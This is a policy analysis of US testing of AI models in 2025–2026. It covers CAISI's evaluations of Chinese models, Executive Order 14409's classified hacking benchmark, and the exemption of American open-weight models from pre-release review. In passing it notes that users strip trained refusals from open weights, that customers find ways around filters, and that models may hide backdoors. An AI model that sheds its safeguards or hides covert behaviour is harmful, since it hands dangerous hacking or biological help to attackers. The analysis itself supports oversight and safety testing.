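Processing a 100,000-token document and writing a 10,000-token response would cost about 21 cents with V4 and 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. But if an agent processed the same document, also reread two million stored tokens and wrote 50,000, V4 would cost about 38 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 45 cents. Models also use different numbers of tokens to solve the same problem, so CAISI compared the total cost of each task. It counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures.

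These prices are also for the developers' hosted services, so CAISI's comparison doesn't include the cost of running the weights on an organization's own chips or through an American host.

The censorship test measures how often a model's answers agree with Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the DeepSeek results.

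CAISI tested for Chinese Communist Party narratives, as the Action Plan called for, but the result is not a general measure of political neutrality. A test built around one government's talking points can find only that government's influence, so a model could score perfectly and still be badly slanted in another direction. Winsome Marketing's blog made a weaker objection, that the DeepSeek report did not specify which narratives CAISI had tested or how it judged accuracy. CAISI's later evaluation, however, refers readers to a section of that report for the method.

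The blog also argued that the choice of benchmarks and rival models shaped the 2025 results. Such choices shape any comparison of this kind, and the reversal on cost shows how much they can affect the outcome. In the V4 evaluation, CAISI responded to the concern about benchmarks by stating that it had committed to its tests in advance and had not chosen them by their results. Some of its tests are also private, so developers cannot train on the questions, but outsiders cannot check them either.

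### How officials have used the results

Lutnick used the DeepSeek evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His claim was stronger than NIST's announced finding that the models' security flaws and censorship "may" pose risks. None of the evaluations is binding. Tests of downloaded weights also have little bearing on Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek, which rested mostly on concerns about the app and the hosted service.

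The results may have more practical effect on purchasing. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with GSA to support evaluations for the USAi platform. An agency choosing a model for an email assistant could use the hijacking results directly.

The center has published much less about backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior", which worry officials most in downloaded weights. Its duties, as listed by NIST, include looking for such behavior, but none of the findings it announced from September 2025 to July 2026 concerns a backdoor. A model could score well on ordinary tests and still contain one. The three evaluations from May to July 2026 also left out censorship, although the Action Plan had specifically asked for publications on it. CAISI had turned mostly to hacking, which is probably the more urgent problem.

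The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a translation on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (*美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守*, 2026). CAISI's fastest evaluation, of Kimi K3, took a week and based its overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark. A 72-hour assessment could warn companies about obvious weaknesses but would have to leave out most of what CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

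Funding also limits the center's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the work rigorous, but describes the center's funding as precarious and its budget as about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

The tests have become part of the case in Congress for American open models. The House committees cited NIST's finding on GLM-5.3 in November 2026, and the first group of recommendations in their report is headed "Build the American Alternative". The committees concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance that customers want. A year earlier, when Lutnick announced that American AI dominated, CAISI's scores for gpt-oss had already pointed to part of that problem.

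## Pre-release testing and the exemption for American open models

CAISI has mostly tested Chinese models after their release. Officials have a chance to test American developers' models earlier. In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary process for testing the most capable models before release, but officials have reportedly excluded open-weight models.

### The security measures in the Action Plan

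The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites the 2025 Action Plan's call to remove onerous regulations. But the plan also kept two safeguards from the Biden years, neither of which appears in its section on open models.

The AI Action Plan told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, namely whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the results public or include every leading company. In May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

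All five companies mainly sell access to closed models. An agreement could still cover an open-weight model from one of them, such as a successor to OpenAI's gpt-oss, but testing is voluntary and CAISI has no power to block a release.

The other safeguard was screening orders for synthetic DNA. The plan called for institutions with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers' identities. Biden's order had put a similar condition on research grants. Trump's plan added that the government should enforce the requirement instead of accepting voluntary assurances, and that suppliers should share data to help spot suspicious customers.

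Screening happens when a person tries to buy DNA, so it works no matter which model they used. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and gets help designing a virus still has to obtain the genetic material. Of the two safeguards, only screening can still stop someone who already has the weights.

Screening has gaps, though. The funding condition does not bind a buyer without a federal grant, who can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Protein-design models might also change a dangerous sequence enough that screening software fails to recognize it. Screening also does nothing about hacking, which requires no laboratory materials.

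### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Hacking is the only danger that the testing in Executive Order 14409 covers. The text in the Federal Register sets out the process as follows:

1. Within 60 days, by 1 August 2026, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for covered frontier models.
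2. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

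The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The partners could use the extra time to find and fix flaws in their own software. In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed. He also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

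Although developers choose whether to provide access, they cannot refuse an NSA assessment. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, complained that the agency decides using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold, and that the public will not get to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when the government sets standards.

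Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The word "publication" clearly fits open weights. But the clause only prevents officials from reading that section as authorizing mandatory licensing. It does not limit their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict two of Anthropic's closed models.

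The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption comes from the framework that officials wrote afterwards, so they could presumably drop it without a new presidential order.

The order also reduced CAISI's role, at least for a time. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, so either the pause was short or it did not apply to Chinese models.

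### The framework shown to companies in August

Officials finished the framework around the deadline and went through it with company staff on 4 August. They have not published the text, and outsiders know about it only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies taking part in the process will get the details.

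The fullest account is Ramkumar's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The framework asks companies to submit a model before release if it is American, closed and "state-of-the-art" on benchmarks of hacking performance. That would probably include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to take part. American open-weight models, including Nvidia's, are exempt. The three people who spoke to Dahlkamp and colleagues also said the vetting would not apply to open models.

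Guancha (2026), a Chinese nationalist news site, cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models are not subject to the tests either. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), also drawing on the American press, adds that open-weight models exempt at first might have to undergo review later if their capabilities increase sharply. Neither account explains how large an increase would trigger review or who would measure it.

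The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to join or if officials defined covered models too narrowly. The exemption creates a gap by narrowing which models are covered, and officials seem to have chosen it deliberately. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office hosted the August meeting, said at a security conference around the same time that the government wanted to support American open-source AI, according to Guancha.

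Testing is voluntary, but the companies it covers may feel pressure to take part. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. OpenAI had delayed its newest tools while officials completed the framework. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large companies take part, the process could become the standard for judging whether a developer has been careful. A company that publishes open weights avoids that pressure for now, but it also cannot say that the government tested its model.

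The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not learn which companies are covered, what criteria the government uses or who the trusted partners are. This secrecy is a problem for open developers even though they are exempt. A startup that was not at the meeting has only press reports to rely on, so it cannot tell what would end its exemption. It might spend months training a strong model and then learn, shortly before publishing the weights, that officials expect to test it.

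### What the September accord and the October task force added

The order that Trump signed on 29 September mostly changes terminology, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Stanciuc reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, or until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The wording could affect developers of open models if a later rule uses it to decide which models are covered.

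An industry accord signed the same day deals more with safety. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, along with OpenAI's president. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The steps are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding".

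These steps concern how a company runs itself, whether or not it publishes its models' weights. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, and an auditor could check whether they first ran the safety tests they had promised. But auditing a company's controls does not test what a particular model can do. The smaller American developers that focus on open models, including Reflection AI, Arcee and Ai2, did not sign.

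In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry form its own body to set safety and security standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier suggested a body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. But federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. Without a similar law for AI, a developer could refuse to join the industry body and publish its weights anyway.

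Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has also told AI laboratories to report incidents. A developer of open-weight models can report what happens during training or on its own hosted service, but it will seldom know what people do with downloaded copies. If the 120 days began in mid-October, they will end in mid-February 2027. Vinh Nguyen, an outside expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, listed open-weight security among the priorities he recommended for the task force. Press accounts of the order, the accord and the task force report no change to the exemption.

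### Three models with the same hacking ability

Suppose three developers each finish a model on 1 March, and all three models would score just above the NSA's threshold. One is a closed American model, one an American open-weight model and one a Chinese open-weight model. The framework, as reporters have described it, would treat them as follows.

| Question | Closed American model | American open-weight model | Chinese open-weight model |
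|---|---|---|---|
| What do officials ask for before release? | Access for up to 30 days | Nothing | Nothing |
| When could others first get the model? | 31 March, if the developer gives the full 30 days | 1 March | 1 March |
| Who gets it first? | Trusted partners | Everyone | Everyone |
| When can the government test it? | From 1 March | After publication, unless the developer offers access | After publication, or earlier if the developer hosts it first |
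| What can follow a bad result? | Stronger filters, a delay or withdrawal | Warnings and patches | Warnings, patches and limits on federal use |

In the first case, banks and utilities can look for flaws in their software before criminals have the same help. The company can also keep the model from the public if the tests go badly, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If customers later find new ways around the filters, the company can respond to those too.

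The American open developer could get some of the same benefits voluntarily. The order lets developers ask whether their models are covered, and the exemption seems to remove only the expectation that American open developers will ask. The company could offer its model to the NSA or CAISI, then give selected banks hosted access for a month before publishing the weights. If it publishes the weights immediately, attackers and defenders get access on the same day.

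This model should trigger the reported condition about a jump in capabilities, since it matches a leading closed model. But officials would have to learn of the jump before 1 March, either from the developer, from a hosted preview, or by testing an earlier version. Otherwise they would discover it by downloading the published weights, and the condition could then affect only the developer's next model.

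Chinese developers are unlikely to submit their models to an American intelligence agency, regardless of the framework's terms. But some have unintentionally given American officials time to test their models before releasing the weights. CAISI tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot was offering it only as a hosted service, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. American officials could therefore know more about a Chinese open-weight model before its weights are released than about an American one published without a preview.

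### How long the lag can justify the exemption

The obvious reason to exempt open models from pre-release testing is that they are less capable than the best closed models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail them by four to seven months in hacking, which gives a rough idea of how long that reason will last.

If a closed model first reached the NSA's threshold on 1 August 2026, the day the benchmark was due, an open-weight model would reach it between December 2026 and March 2027, assuming a lag of four to seven months. With the 2025 lag of six to ten months, it would reach it between February and June 2027. Some closed models may have passed the threshold before August, so an open-weight model could already be above it. Outsiders cannot check because the threshold is classified.

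The length of the lag matters less if officials only care about the most capable models. Trump's order calls for a threshold, which suggests a fixed level of ability. But Ramkumar's sources describe models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, which suggests a comparison with the best current models. Suppose the threshold is 60 points. A closed model scores 60 in August, and its successor scores 75 in January, when an open model scores 62. The open model is above the threshold but is not state-of-the-art. If officials only test state-of-the-art models, open models could stay exempt for as long as they trail closed ones, however dangerous they become.

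The fixed level makes more sense for hacking. A hospital with old software is no safer from an open model just because a closed model has become even better at breaking in. And if the closed model's filters work, the open model may be the first one criminals can use for such attacks.

An open developer also needs early warning more than a closed one does. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer restrict access or improve its monitoring, and users may soon remove the model's trained refusals.

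### Removing dangerous material from the training data

The developer of an open model can also make it less dangerous before release by limiting what it learns. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

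So the method did double the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still improved on its predecessor by 48 percentage points, instead of 57.5. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain, and the model it released was far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

This is not very surprising, because breaking into a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing one. Removing the rest of the ability might make the model worse at ordinary programming, which few customers would accept. Fine-tuning could also restore some of what Moonshot took out. Filtering may work better for dangers that depend on specialized knowledge, such as unusual laboratory methods, than for hacking.

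The result is a good reason to measure the risk that remains after a developer adds safeguards. Moonshot's precaution could have sounded reassuring if the company had announced it without the scores. An outside test before release would show officials whether such a precaution had worked while they could still ask the developer to wait.

### The case for leaving open models out

Supporters of the exemption can use NTIA's 2024 argument that testing the leading closed models already gives warning of what open models will soon be able to do. The clearinghouse can use the time before open models catch up to get flaws patched. This depends on closed models staying ahead and on organizations installing the patches promptly.

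Defenders also need models they can run privately on confidential code. A delay before publication would make security teams wait unless they were among the trusted partners. But the delay need not last more than a month, and most of the flaws these teams are looking for have been in the software much longer.

The argument about competition is stronger. OpenAI and Google have lawyers and government specialists to negotiate a classified review, while a startup or university may have none. A month's wait is also long relative to a lag of four to seven months, and Chinese developers would not face it. If the review made American open models noticeably later than Chinese ones, it would work against the Action Plan's aim of making American models the world's standard.

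Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg fear that a small group of gatekeepers will control AI, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that powerful abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to keep the benefits of openness but build an emergency brake for the most advanced models. According to Guancha, the exemption was a defeat for Amodei, who had called for compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was absent from the July letter supporting open weights.

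Most of these points justify exempting most open models. A new model that is no better at hacking than one already on Hugging Face adds little risk, and reviewing it would waste the developer's and the NSA's time. The same points are much less convincing for the first American open-weight model to pass the threshold. That model would give everyone an ability that companies running closed services had at least tried to control, and nobody could withdraw it. Asking its developer for up to 30 days of access would be a small burden by comparison.

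Officials could write this into the framework fairly simply. They could invite an open developer to take part if early results suggest its model will pass the threshold and clearly beat the best model already available to download. Testers would need a version with the refusals removed. The confidentiality terms would still matter even though the developer plans to publish the weights, because a leak during testing would take away its chance to delay the release.

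### What the government could require

The government could not use Executive Order 14409 to compel an open developer to submit a model for such a test. Trump cited only the Constitution and federal law in general as his authority for the order, and section 3(c) rules out reading the testing provisions as a licensing power. Officials would need another legal basis to require the test.

The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from companies, and Biden used it to require reports on large models and their test results. Under that law, requiring a company to share results it already has is easier to defend than requiring it to hand over a working model. The power to collect information also does not obviously include the power to delay a release. Export controls could restrict the transfer of unpublished weights, but BIS would probably have to change its rule on published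 technology before it could stop a public release.

Congress could settle the matter with a new law. The Congressional Research Service points to two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before companies deploy them, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines security testing for frontier models. A law that required developers to submit a model and wait 30 days would probably be easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that required government approval to publish, though a court might still object to the wait.

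Congress would also have to fund the work. The order relies on agencies' existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for tasks such as developing the benchmark. Adding open models would increase the number of companies and models to test.

An agency can usually require testing from developers that receive federal help by making it a condition of a new grant, contract or allocation of computing time. This would cover only a few open models, and a company with enough private money could avoid it. But the Department of Energy could ask Arcee for such a test before the company publishes Genesis-Science-1, without waiting for Congress or for a change to the August framework.
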